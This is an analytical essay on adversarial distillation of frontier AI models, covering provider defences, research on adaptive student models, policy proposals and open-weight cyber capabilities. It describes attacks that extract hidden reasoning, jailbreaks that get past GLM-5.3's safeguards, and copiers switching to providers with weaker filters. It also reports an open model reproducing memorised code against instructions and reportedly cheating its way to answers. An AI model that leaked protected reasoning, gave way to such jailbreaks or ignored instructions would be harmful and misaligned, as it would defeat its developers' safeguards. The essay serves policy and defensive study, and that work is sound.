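Anthropic said in February 2026 that copiers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its routes for education, security research and start-ups, and that it had tightened verification for all three. The Tribune reported that OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls after the extraction attempts in July. Since 20 November, companies that connect outside customers directly to OpenAI's models have also needed its approval, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). Companies that only build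 a model into their own app don't need approval.

Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts under invented names. They work less well against accounts that belong to real people, whether the copier stole the keys or a reseller's agent paid somebody to show a passport. They also don't stop copiers from using transcripts that a reseller has already collected and sold.

Once a copier has accounts, the provider has to distinguish the copier's requests from everyone else's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* points out that every common method of distillation also has harmless uses. A student may ask for each step of a proof, and a teacher may ask a model to grade essays and explain the marks. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. A single such prompt would go unnoticed, but it looks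 very different when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sorts the clues to copying into four groups: what a request asks for, who is asking, where the request comes from, and how the account behaves over time. Anthropic, for instance, linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. Linking accounts can catch a copier whose individual accounts all look normal, but it takes time for a pattern to appear.

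Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after a campaign began, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. At its peak rate, Alibaba's alleged campaign would have made about 250,000 exchanges in two hours, which is still a useful dataset but a tiny fraction of the 151 million exchanges Anthropic counted over three months. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the number rose over the summer. The speed of bans is more informative than their number, because a rising number could mean either better detection or more copiers.

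### Filters and protected reasoning

The next defences examine the requests and replies themselves. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to recognise attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests, using past successful attacks as examples. It also has separate classifiers for requests and replies, and checks what the model sends to outside tools, because reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer.

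Providers have also changed how they handle their models' hidden reasoning. Customers' software receives this reasoning encrypted and sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue where it left off. In the summer, copiers found ways to get a model to output this reasoning as readable text. GPT-6.2 therefore ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and OpenAI no longer lets older, less protected models read the reasoning of newer ones. Anthropic has introduced similar limits, and only the organisation that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting reasoning.

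Anthropic reported on 12 October that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%, citing "early evidence". It measured this by counting the reasoning tokens extracted on its own platform, and no outsider has audited the figure. The count can include only extraction that Anthropic recognises, so a copier who found an undetected method or moved to another company's model would increase the reported reduction. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

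Even a real cut of 99% could leave a large campaign with plenty of data. One per cent of Alibaba's exchanges would be about 1.5 million, though the true remainder would be smaller because not all of the exchanges contained reasoning. Anthropic's August risk report counted an attack with roughly 10,000 transcripts as successful if the student model clearly improved.

OpenAI's figures come from a controlled test in which six kinds of AI attacker saw only what an outside user can see and adapted their tactics to the target's responses. On average, they recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% of attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. At a rate of 0.2%, the 16,000 extraction requests OpenAI counted over two days in July would have yielded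 about 32 reasoning traces.

The comparison changes two things at once, because GPT-6.2 Astra is both newer and better protected. OpenAI has started to apply some of the new safeguards to GPT-6 Astra, which would allow a cleaner test. OpenAI didn't say how often the new filters block ordinary requests. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic put its own system's false-positive rate below 0.1% and compared the system's strength to that of its filters against help with bioweapons.

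### Students that adapt

Hiding a model's reasoning protects it from copying only if the visible answers and summaries are much worse for training than the full reasoning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, using small student models that learned mathematics. They first used an open-weight teacher so that they could compare its full reasoning traces with approximate ones rebuilt from summaries and answers. The student trained on the rebuilt traces did worse right after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning the two students did about equally well on hard problems.

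The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, and full and rebuilt traces again gave similar results. They conclude that providers have been testing their defences too early, because a serious copier would continue with reinforcement learning. However, their student models had no more than 3 billion weights, and answers in mathematics are easy to check automatically.

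Hiding a model's reasoning appeared to be a more effective defence in OpenAI's experiment on hacking skills. One student model learned from the teacher's visible output and the other from its full traces, including its hidden reasoning. The scores below are from ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro, another cybersecurity test. The high limit allowed the student about 520,000 tokens per task and the low limit about 16,000.

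| Test | Training so far | Token limit | Visible output | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Fine-tuning only | High | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | Reinforcement learning added | High | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | Reinforcement learning added | Low | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Fine-tuning only | High | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Reinforcement learning added | High | 30.6% | 38.4% |

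With plenty of tokens, the student without the traces scored about 27% lower on ExploitBench and 20% lower on SEC-bench Pro after reinforcement learning, so hiding the traces did limit what it learned. But its jump from 1.5% after fine-tuning to 30.6% after reinforcement learning supports Javaheri and colleagues' main point. A test straight after fine-tuning would have suggested that visible output taught the student almost nothing about hacking. Some of the jump presumably came from the reinforcement learning itself, and running the same reinforcement learning on a student that had skipped distillation would have shown how much.

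Researchers have also tried altering the visible text so that a student model learns poorly from it. Antidistillation sampling slightly changes the teacher model's choice of words, which also makes the teacher less accurate. Javaheri and colleagues tried three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student did worse after fine-tuning but nearly caught up with a student trained on unaltered text after reinforcement learning. Only the highest strength did lasting damage, but few customers would pay for a model that had lost 86% of its performance, and even a 10% loss would probably be too much.

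The same method had looked stronger in earlier tests because those tests assumed a passive student, one that trains on whatever it receives. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (June 2026), Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues found that whether a defence appears to work depends on how fully the copier uses the options it has. Strong alterations made a passive student less accurate than a student with no distillation at all, so the text appeared useless. They also cite a result from the same year in which an adaptive student substantially outperformed a passive one under the same rules. *The Distillation Game* (2026) likewise recommends testing every defence on adaptive students, and found that even passive ones learned something from summaries.

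A newer method, described in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), changes the style of the teacher model's reasoning. In one test, student models still did badly at school arithmetic when trained on a software paraphrase of that reasoning. The paper calls paraphrasing a legacy attack, so a well-funded copier would have better tools.

This research doesn't contradict OpenAI's 0.2%, because OpenAI's attackers did adapt. But they were trying to recover hidden traces, whereas a student model can adapt to learn more from text that OpenAI shows to everyone, and neither company's headline figure measures that. A provider could withhold more of the answer, but this would hurt a researcher who wanted a complete proof as much as it would hurt a copier.

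Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in filters for specific dangerous subjects. They cite Fable 5, which refused cybersecurity requests and reportedly stopped a rival from copying its hacking skills that way. The rival, apparently Zhipu, then turned to another American company's model.

### Sharing warning signs

When a copier switches providers like this, the second company has to detect the copying on its own unless the first shares what it knows. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The three companies had founded the Forum with Microsoft in 2023. Security companies have also long shared information on attackers. OpenAI sent its findings on the July campaign to government channels as well. In September,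 CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies.

Sharing information has already helped to identify copiers. Anthropic traced some of the campaigns it announced in February partly through partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It is less clear how many campaigns this sharing has stopped.

Cloud companies are the biggest gap in these defences. In an example from CNAS, a copier divides its requests to GPT-5.5 between OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so each company sees only part of the campaign. A request to Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service goes to Amazon, which promises that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". That promise matters to hospitals and banks, but it can also keep Anthropic from detecting a copier. Cloud companies also have less reason than model developers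 to look for copying, because they don't depend on any one model staying ahead and they sell access to models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

At the end of September, OpenAI was still working to give partner-hosted versions of its models the same protections as those it hosts itself, Tom's Hardware reported. It recommends that developers and their partners agree on when to act against an account. That would prevent a copier from simply choosing the most tolerant host, and it wouldn't require Amazon to hand over customers' conversations.

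### Proposals for laws and sanctions

A company can close an account, but it can do little else to a laboratory in another country. In its April 2026 memo, the White House announced that the government would help American companies defend themselves and would hold foreign copiers accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter such copying. In November, OpenAI was still calling for tighter controls on chip exports and for legislation that would let the government sanction foreign companies for extracting capabilities.

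Anthropic also supports chip controls, partly because copying on this scale takes a lot of computing power. That fits the process Javaheri and colleagues describe, in which reinforcement learning needs far more computing power than the fine-tuning before it. A laboratory short of chips would get less from the same stolen answers.

CNAS argues that policymakers have enough evidence to act now, and recommends measures to detect and deter the campaigns. It cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges announced in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 6.4 billion in the dataset DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. It also thinks that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't keep paying for something that didn't work. It proposes controlled experiments, closer study of what Chinese developers say about distillation, and an investigation of the resale trade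 to measure the effect better.

Sanctions on a company and limits on its open-weight models need different evidence. To justify sanctions, the government would have to show who ran the accounts, which it can do fairly well with logs, payment records and internet addresses. To restrict a model as a product of copying, it would have to show that answers collected through those accounts were used to train the model and made a difference to it. The companies accused of copying hold most of that evidence.

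OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked for limits on open models linked to unauthorised distillation. Such limits could stop American companies from hosting or building on those models, but couldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. A rule based on a model's tested abilities would be easier to apply than one based on whether it was distilled from another model. GLM-5.3, for example, can build a working attack on software whether or not Zhipu copied that skill. But such a rule would also cover American open-weight models with the same abilities, which is presumably one reason companies that publish weights resist it.

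### Objections to the proposals

The companies asking for these rules would profit from them. US officials have privately estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit. CNAS limits its definition of adversarial distillation to copying for foreign adversaries, but OpenAI's November policy applies to anyone who builds an alternative to OpenAI's models. They may not use its models to write training data, grade answers or filter a dataset, even on behalf of someone else. An American start-up competing with OpenAI therefore can't use the best tools for this work, though OpenAI can. Customers would probably pay more if many start-ups gave up as a result.

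Critics also accuse the laboratories of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on much of the public internet. Lichtenberg (2026) noted the irony in the headline of *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* with the phrase "How the turn tables". The accusation weakens the companies' complaint that copying is unfair, but not their safety argument, because a copy that can help someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous however the laboratory got the training data for the original model.

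It is also unclear whether the law protects the companies. Variant's *License to Distill* reads Anthropic's February report as claiming, in effect, that distilling a competitor's model is illegal, and treats that as an open question. Anthropic's terms forbid distilling its models, but a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, and a company that bought transcripts from a broker may never have done so.

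Uncertainty about how much distillation contributes to Chinese companies' progress is a stronger objection to sweeping rules than to account bans. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that distillation was far from the only factor in their progress. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to find out how much it contributes before they add restrictions on models.

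CNAS acknowledges that it would be hard to find out how much Chinese models gained from American models' answers. Training the same model with and without those answers would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't settle the question. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag in abstract reasoning, which could be because Chinese companies copied the subjects that are easiest to copy or because they spent their money on the most useful skills. A company can close a fraudulent account without resolving this uncertainty, but it matters a good deal when a government decides whether to ban a model that thousands of developers use.

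### What legitimate users lose

Developers notice the new defences first. Their software often shortens a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming a tool's output. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI then discards the reasoning that came after the changed text. The model has to think again, which costs more, takes longer and can produce a worse answer. OpenAI recommends that developers only add to a conversation, or shorten it with an OpenAI feature that keeps the later reasoning. Some of Anthropic's customers have also had to rewrite their software.

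At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a company whose agents send 10,000 legitimate requests a day would have about ten wrongly blocked each day. These errors will probably affect people who ask a model to explain its steps more often than other users, because their requests look most like those of copiers. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so a customer can be charged for a request the filter blocked by mistake. Anthropic loses revenue too, and says it has turned away trillions of tokens in paid traffic.

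Researchers in excluded countries have lost more. Zhang and colleagues found many of them using shadow APIs. If account checks close these, the researchers may be unable to repeat other people's experiments on the leading models. They could use open-weight models for some work, but not to study how Claude behaves.

Detection also depends on information about all users, including payment details, locations and habits of use. Anthropic's identity checks and 30-day storage of traffic add to the data it holds. Honest customers have to trust the company to protect that data and not use it for anything else. When companies share warning signs, one company's error can spread to the others. A researcher whose university account looks like part of a network could lose access to several models at once, so companies that act on shared information need a common way for users to appeal.

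Hidden reasoning is a particular problem for outside safety researchers, who read a model's traces for signs that it is deceiving users or knows it is being tested. A summary may omit those signs. Javaheri and colleagues could compare summaries with full traces from Claude and GPT only because they used an extraction attack, which they then reported to the companies. They could not do the same for Gemini because Google had already fixed the weakness. OpenAI's November policy forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning, which would rule out similar work unless OpenAI makes exceptions. However, summaries reportedly stop models from revealing passwords and API keys they have memorised.

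### Licensed access

Providers could reduce some of these drawbacks by giving approved users more access than the public gets. Anthropic already does this for security professionals, and it offers 10,000 scientists free or cheap access to Claude for up to a year, verifying a senior researcher in each team. A similar programme could let outside safety researchers read full traces on the provider's machines if they agreed not to train models on the traces. The provider would have to let them publish unflattering results, or the programme would be of little use as a check. The provider would also need to accept applicants from smaller institutions and more than one country.

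A licence could also cover training on a model's outputs, and limited versions of this already exist. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil custom versions of its models, and several companies let outsiders use distillation for products that don't compete with theirs. Anthropic's terms forbid training on Claude's outputs without its permission, so it could sell that permission to a competitor without any change in the law.

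Price need not be an obstacle to licensing. If Alibaba's exchanges held about 1.5 trillion tokens, they would have cost at most $75 million at Fable 5's list price, which is less than the cost of one large training run. A licence would have to compete with resellers who charge a tenth to a third of the official price, so buyers would need other reasons to choose it, such as clean data, reliable service and the right to sell the resulting model in the United States.

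In return, the provider would need some way to check what the buyer did. An independent auditor could compare the training data with the provider's logs and test the student for dangerous abilities before release. The tests would have to cover subjects outside the licensed data, since a student can improve at hacking or biology by learning from harmless answers. The buyer would also have to promise filters and monitoring on its own service, which it could hardly do if it published the weights. A licence might therefore allow open weights only for students that the auditor had found to pose little marginal risk.

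Licensing would work best for universities, start-ups and companies in allied countries, which account for little of the copying that Anthropic and OpenAI have described. Anthropic cites national security in refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, so it would have to reverse that policy before Alibaba or Moonshot could buy a licence. The US government would probably object to the change.

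## Does limiting access backfire?

A limit on access backfires if the people it shuts out do more harm with unofficial copies than they would have done with the original model and its safeguards. The following calculation uses illustrative numbers to show what this depends on.

### An illustrative model of harm

Suppose that would-be misusers would cause one unit of harm with a frontier model that had no safeguards. Let $s$ be the share of this harm that official safeguards block, $c$ the capability of an unofficial copy relative to the original, and $r$ the share of would-be misusers who reach a copy when they can't get the original. Assume that the copy has no safeguards and that harm rises in proportion to capability. Broad release of the original then leaves $1 - s$ of the harm. Restriction keeps every misuser away from the original and leaves $r \times c$, so it is the better policy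 when

$$r \times c < 1 - s$$

With $s = 0.9$, $c = 0.5$ and $r = 0.3$, broad release leaves 0.10 and restriction leaves 0.15. Restriction backfires here because misusers who would have faced good filters instead use a mediocre copy with no filters.

This version assumes that nobody copies a model on general sale, which is clearly wrong. Suppose instead that broad release also feeds copies, and that 20% of misusers adopt one. The other 80% still face the official safeguards, so broad release leaves

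$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.18$$

That is more than 0.15, so restriction is now the better policy. If $a$ is the share of misusers who would use a copy even under broad release, restriction is better when

$$(r - a) \times c < (1 - a)(1 - s)$$

With the values above, the two policies tie at $a = 0.125$. Whether a limit backfired therefore depends on how many of the people using copies would otherwise have used the original. The total number using copies is weak evidence. Restriction may also make copies worse by depriving copiers of training material. If it lowered $c$ from 0.5 to 0.3, restriction would leave only 0.09 and would be the better policy even if nobody copied the broadly released model.

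The formula leaves out time and what honest users lose when they can't use the model. A copy that appears five months after the original does no harm in those months, and defenders may use that time to fix the flaws it could have exploited. The assumption about capability is also crude. Kimi K3 scored a little under half as well as the best American models on flaws in Chrome but never took full control of its target, so it was useless to an attacker who needed full control.

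### Demand after the June withdrawal

Qwable-v1, a home-made imitation of Fable 5, appeared three days after the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. It relied on sessions recorded while Fable was still on sale, so its timing is weak evidence that limits cause copying. The shutdown may have increased interest in such models, though Fable's launch and weeks of news coverage could have done the same.

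Some of the attention went to a rival, Zhipu, which released GLM-5.2 four days after the order. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model "rocked the internet" that weekend by matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, so at most the order brought the model more users.

Lower prices would have attracted users to Chinese models even without limits on access. The Next Web's *A cheap Chinese AI model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that GLM-5.2 cost a fraction of what American companies charge for similar performance. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that hacking tasks both models always solved cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6. In a similar comparison, the figures were 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 for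 Opus 4.5.

Demand from excluded regions is better evidence that limits push people towards unofficial routes, because customers there have no official one. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to compile an atlas of venom toxins and build software that redesigned them. The stated aim was new painkillers, but the atlas also covered toxins that paralyse. Anthropic banned the account in May for evading its regional limits.

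These researchers were using the original model, so the regional limit hadn't led them to a model without safeguards. In the formula, they are among the people who face $s$, although $s$ is lower for them because monitoring works less well.

The laboratories that distilled Claude are a different case. Anthropic doesn't sell to them, so they used fraudulent accounts. But its terms forbid customers anywhere from training on Claude's answers without permission, so selling openly in China would not have made the practice legitimate. The laboratories would also have kept their main incentive, because good answers from someone else's model save time and computing power in a fiercely competitive market. The regional ban probably explains their use of fraudulent accounts better than their decision to copy Claude.

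### Zhipu's change of target

Anthropic sells models with different levels of protection, which allows a rough comparison. All the distillation it has reported since February targeted models on general sale.

| Claude models | Who could use them | Distillation Anthropic reported, March–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus models | Customers in supported regions | Nearly all of about 190 million exchanges |
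| Fable 5 | The same customers, with stronger filters | Zhipu tried to copy its hacking skills and gave up |
| Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 | Vetted organisations only | None seen |

Supporters of tight restriction would predict this pattern. A short customer list leaves copiers few accounts to buy or steal, and it also prevents them from practicing their extraction techniques. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory used the few that worked in a much larger campaign. A copier can run such a trial only on a model it can query many thousands of times.

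The comparison is weaker than it looks because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same underlying model, so a laboratory that wanted most of Mythos 5's abilities could target Fable 5 instead. Mythos Preview had no public counterpart for its first nine weeks, so the lack of attempts against it is more informative. But Anthropic can count only the attempts it notices, and a small group of outsiders had reportedly been using Mythos Preview for two weeks before their access became public.

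In the case in the table's middle row, Zhipu wanted its next model, GLM-5.3, to be good at hacking, and first tried to learn from Fable. Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees move to Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, explicitly because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

Fable was on general sale at the time, so this is evidence for strong filters and only indirect evidence for keeping a model from the public. It is also a clear case of displacement, because Zhipu still got solutions to its hacking exercises from a company with weaker protection. The second-choice teacher may have been worse and made GLM-5.3 less capable, but no published test shows that. A safeguard at one company does much less good if a copier can find similar abilities at another.

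The resulting model was good at the skills Zhipu had wanted. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, compares it with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench's Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's tests, in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack. This took eight hours, required 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices.

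GLM-5.3 also fits the fourth step of the backfire argument, that the alternatives have weaker safeguards. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tried 13 attack scenarios on GLM-5.3. The model refused none and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

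A copy this capable makes the formula less favourable to restriction. On ExploitBench alone, $c$ would be about 0.9. With $s$ still at 0.9 and $a$ at 20%, broad release would leave 0.26, and restriction would do better only if fewer than 29% of misusers reached a copy, compared with 36% when $c$ was 0.5. Nobody has measured $r$ or $a$, so these thresholds show how sensitive the answer is to $c$, but not whether restriction does better in practice.

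### How far behind the downloadable models are

If similar models eventually become available to everyone, the main benefit restriction can offer is more time. The research group Epoch AI and AISI have both estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's earlier estimates, which cover general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the latest estimate for hacking.

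| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI's figures show the gap in hacking closing, since its latest range is lower than the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. Epoch's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's latest range, but the two groups use different tests, so it is hard to say whether the gap is still shrinking.

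Comparing GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview gives a shorter lag. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, less than five months after Mythos Preview. Barry's estimate, counted from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, which predate Mythos Preview. ExploitBench covers one kind of task and Epoch's index combines many, so GLM-5.3 may have caught up in building browser attacks while remaining behind in other skills. Irregular's results also suggest this, because it first saw the kind of progress GLM-5.3 made when it tested GPT-5.2, which came out about eight months earlier, in December 2025.

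Memorised code may also have inflated some of GLM-5.3's scores. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, and the model repeatedly reproduced such code even when Irregular forbade it. Closed models rely on memory too, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the gap between them and GLM-5.3 is larger than it seems. But an attacker looking for an unknown flaw in a company's private software would get less help from the model than its score on well-known open-source code suggests.

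Zhipu would have needed time to build GLM-5.3 anyway, so restriction does not explain the whole lag. Two periods are relevant to what Project Glasswing achieved. The public had no model of this class from Anthropic for nine weeks, from 7 April to the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June, and nobody could download a model with comparable skill at attacking browsers for almost five months. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, anyone who found a good jailbreak could have used its hacking skills immediately, and copiers could have started collecting its answers.

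It is harder to tell whether the limits also slowed the copiers down. In Epoch's figures, open-weight models trail by two or three months more in hacking than in general capability. This could be because guarded abilities spread more slowly, or because open-weight developers put less work into hacking until recently.

### What defenders fixed in the meantime

Five months are useful only if defenders use them. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws that they rated high or critical. The slow part was now confirming each flaw, telling the software's maintainers, and writing and distributing a fix.

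Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mythos Preview may not have found all of them, but a jump of that size in one month is hard to explain without it.

The record for open-source software in general is much weaker. By early June, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic asked outsiders to trust it without releasing details.

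In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Glasswing's public ledger nearly five months after the project's launch. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws.

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 202 |
| Reported to the maintainer, not confirmed as fixed | 2,096 |
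| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 247 |

Anthropic's dashboard showed a higher count, 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. Even 421 is only 1.6% of the findings. If maintainers went from 97 fixes in early June to 421 around the start of September, they were fixing about 100 flaws a month. At that pace, fixing the flaws already reported would take them more than a year and a half.

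Maintainers also judged many of the findings less serious than Claude did. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer tool curl, received five reports, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real security flaw. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are genuine, because the ledger contains more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. That comparison is a little unfair, since maintainers can dismiss a false report much faster than they can fix a real flaw.

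The ledger probably omits many of the fixes the partners made in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed more than twice as many bugs in April as the ledger lists for everyone. So the head start seems to have helped well-staffed companies a lot and volunteer projects much less. Another few months of restriction would do little for the volunteers without more people to check reports and write patches.

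Fixing a flaw can temporarily expose it, because open-source developers often publish a fix before it reaches users in an update, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases, producing attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. As capable models become cheaper, updates will have to reach users faster to protect them.

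Schneier also disputes that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, Glasswing's partners could have found many of the same flaws without it, and keeping it from everyone else achieved less than Anthropic suggests. Epoch AI agrees that some early benchmarks made the difference hard to see, but its index shows a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. Both views can be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different abilities. An attacker has to exploit a flaw, whereas a defender can often fix it without building an attack, so restriction may have withheld more from attackers than from defenders who weren't partners.

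### The marginal-risk argument

Opponents of restriction often argue that only a model's marginal risk should count, not everything it can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. The researchers acted as an attacker who had skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

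Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to comply with harmful requests until it refused almost none. It then gave the model a web browser and trained it on biology, including finding errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. The altered model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing. On most tests, some existing open-weight model already came close to gpt-oss as released. OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights would add little risk, and released them.

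The researchers did not give the rival models the same harmful training, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. The true difference was therefore probably smaller, which favours OpenAI. The comparison with o3 is more doubtful, because a closed model is available to attackers only if they can get past its safeguards.

A bigger problem with marginal risk is that the baseline moves, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If ten releases each added 4 points, attackers would gain 40 points, even though every developer could truthfully say it had added little. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid this, but it would also stop a developer from publishing a model that adds nothing to what people can already download.

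The same reasoning can count against release. In Anthropic's internal test of attacks on compiled programs, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. No earlier open-weight model is known to have had similar skills, so publishing GLM-5.3 probably carried a substantial marginal risk. But now that its weights are public, the marginal risk of selling a model like Mythos Preview to everyone is lower than it was in April. The case for restricting any particular model therefore weakens over time, and companies have to make a new case for each stronger model.

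### Tight restriction, staged release and open release

Supporters of tight restriction think some abilities are too dangerous for general sale, even with good filters. Anthropic reached this view about frontier biology after reviewing cases like the venom atlas. Its classifiers could not determine from a technical request whether the user meant to make a medicine or a poison, so it concluded that only programmes for vetted users would be safe. Biology has no equivalent of a software update, but this argument doesn't depend on quick patching. However, vetting excludes honest people who lack the right institution or nationality, and its benefit shrinks once an open-weight model offers the same help.

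Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI would apply a similar limit to published weights. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week, which is too fast for hospitals to match. The slow pace of patching under Glasswing supports his point about hospitals.

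Staged release gives defenders a model before everyone else. Zhipu did this with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Vetted security partners used the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

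Two weeks is much shorter than the months that maintainers have needed to fix reported flaws. The safeguards Zhipu added also had little effect in Anthropic's tests. Zhipu couldn't undo the release of its weights, so it had more reason to wait than a company that offers its model through an API.

Leicht expects staged release to become normal and regrets it. He thinks keeping start-ups away from the best models slows innovation, because many uses emerge only when many people experiment. He would reduce the need for limits by making the world harder to attack, for example by screening orders for biological materials. Such defences would be safer than relying on any lag, but they will take time to build, which is an argument for some delay in releasing the most dangerous abilities until they are in place.

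Supporters of open release argue that defenders outnumber attackers and need tools they control. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

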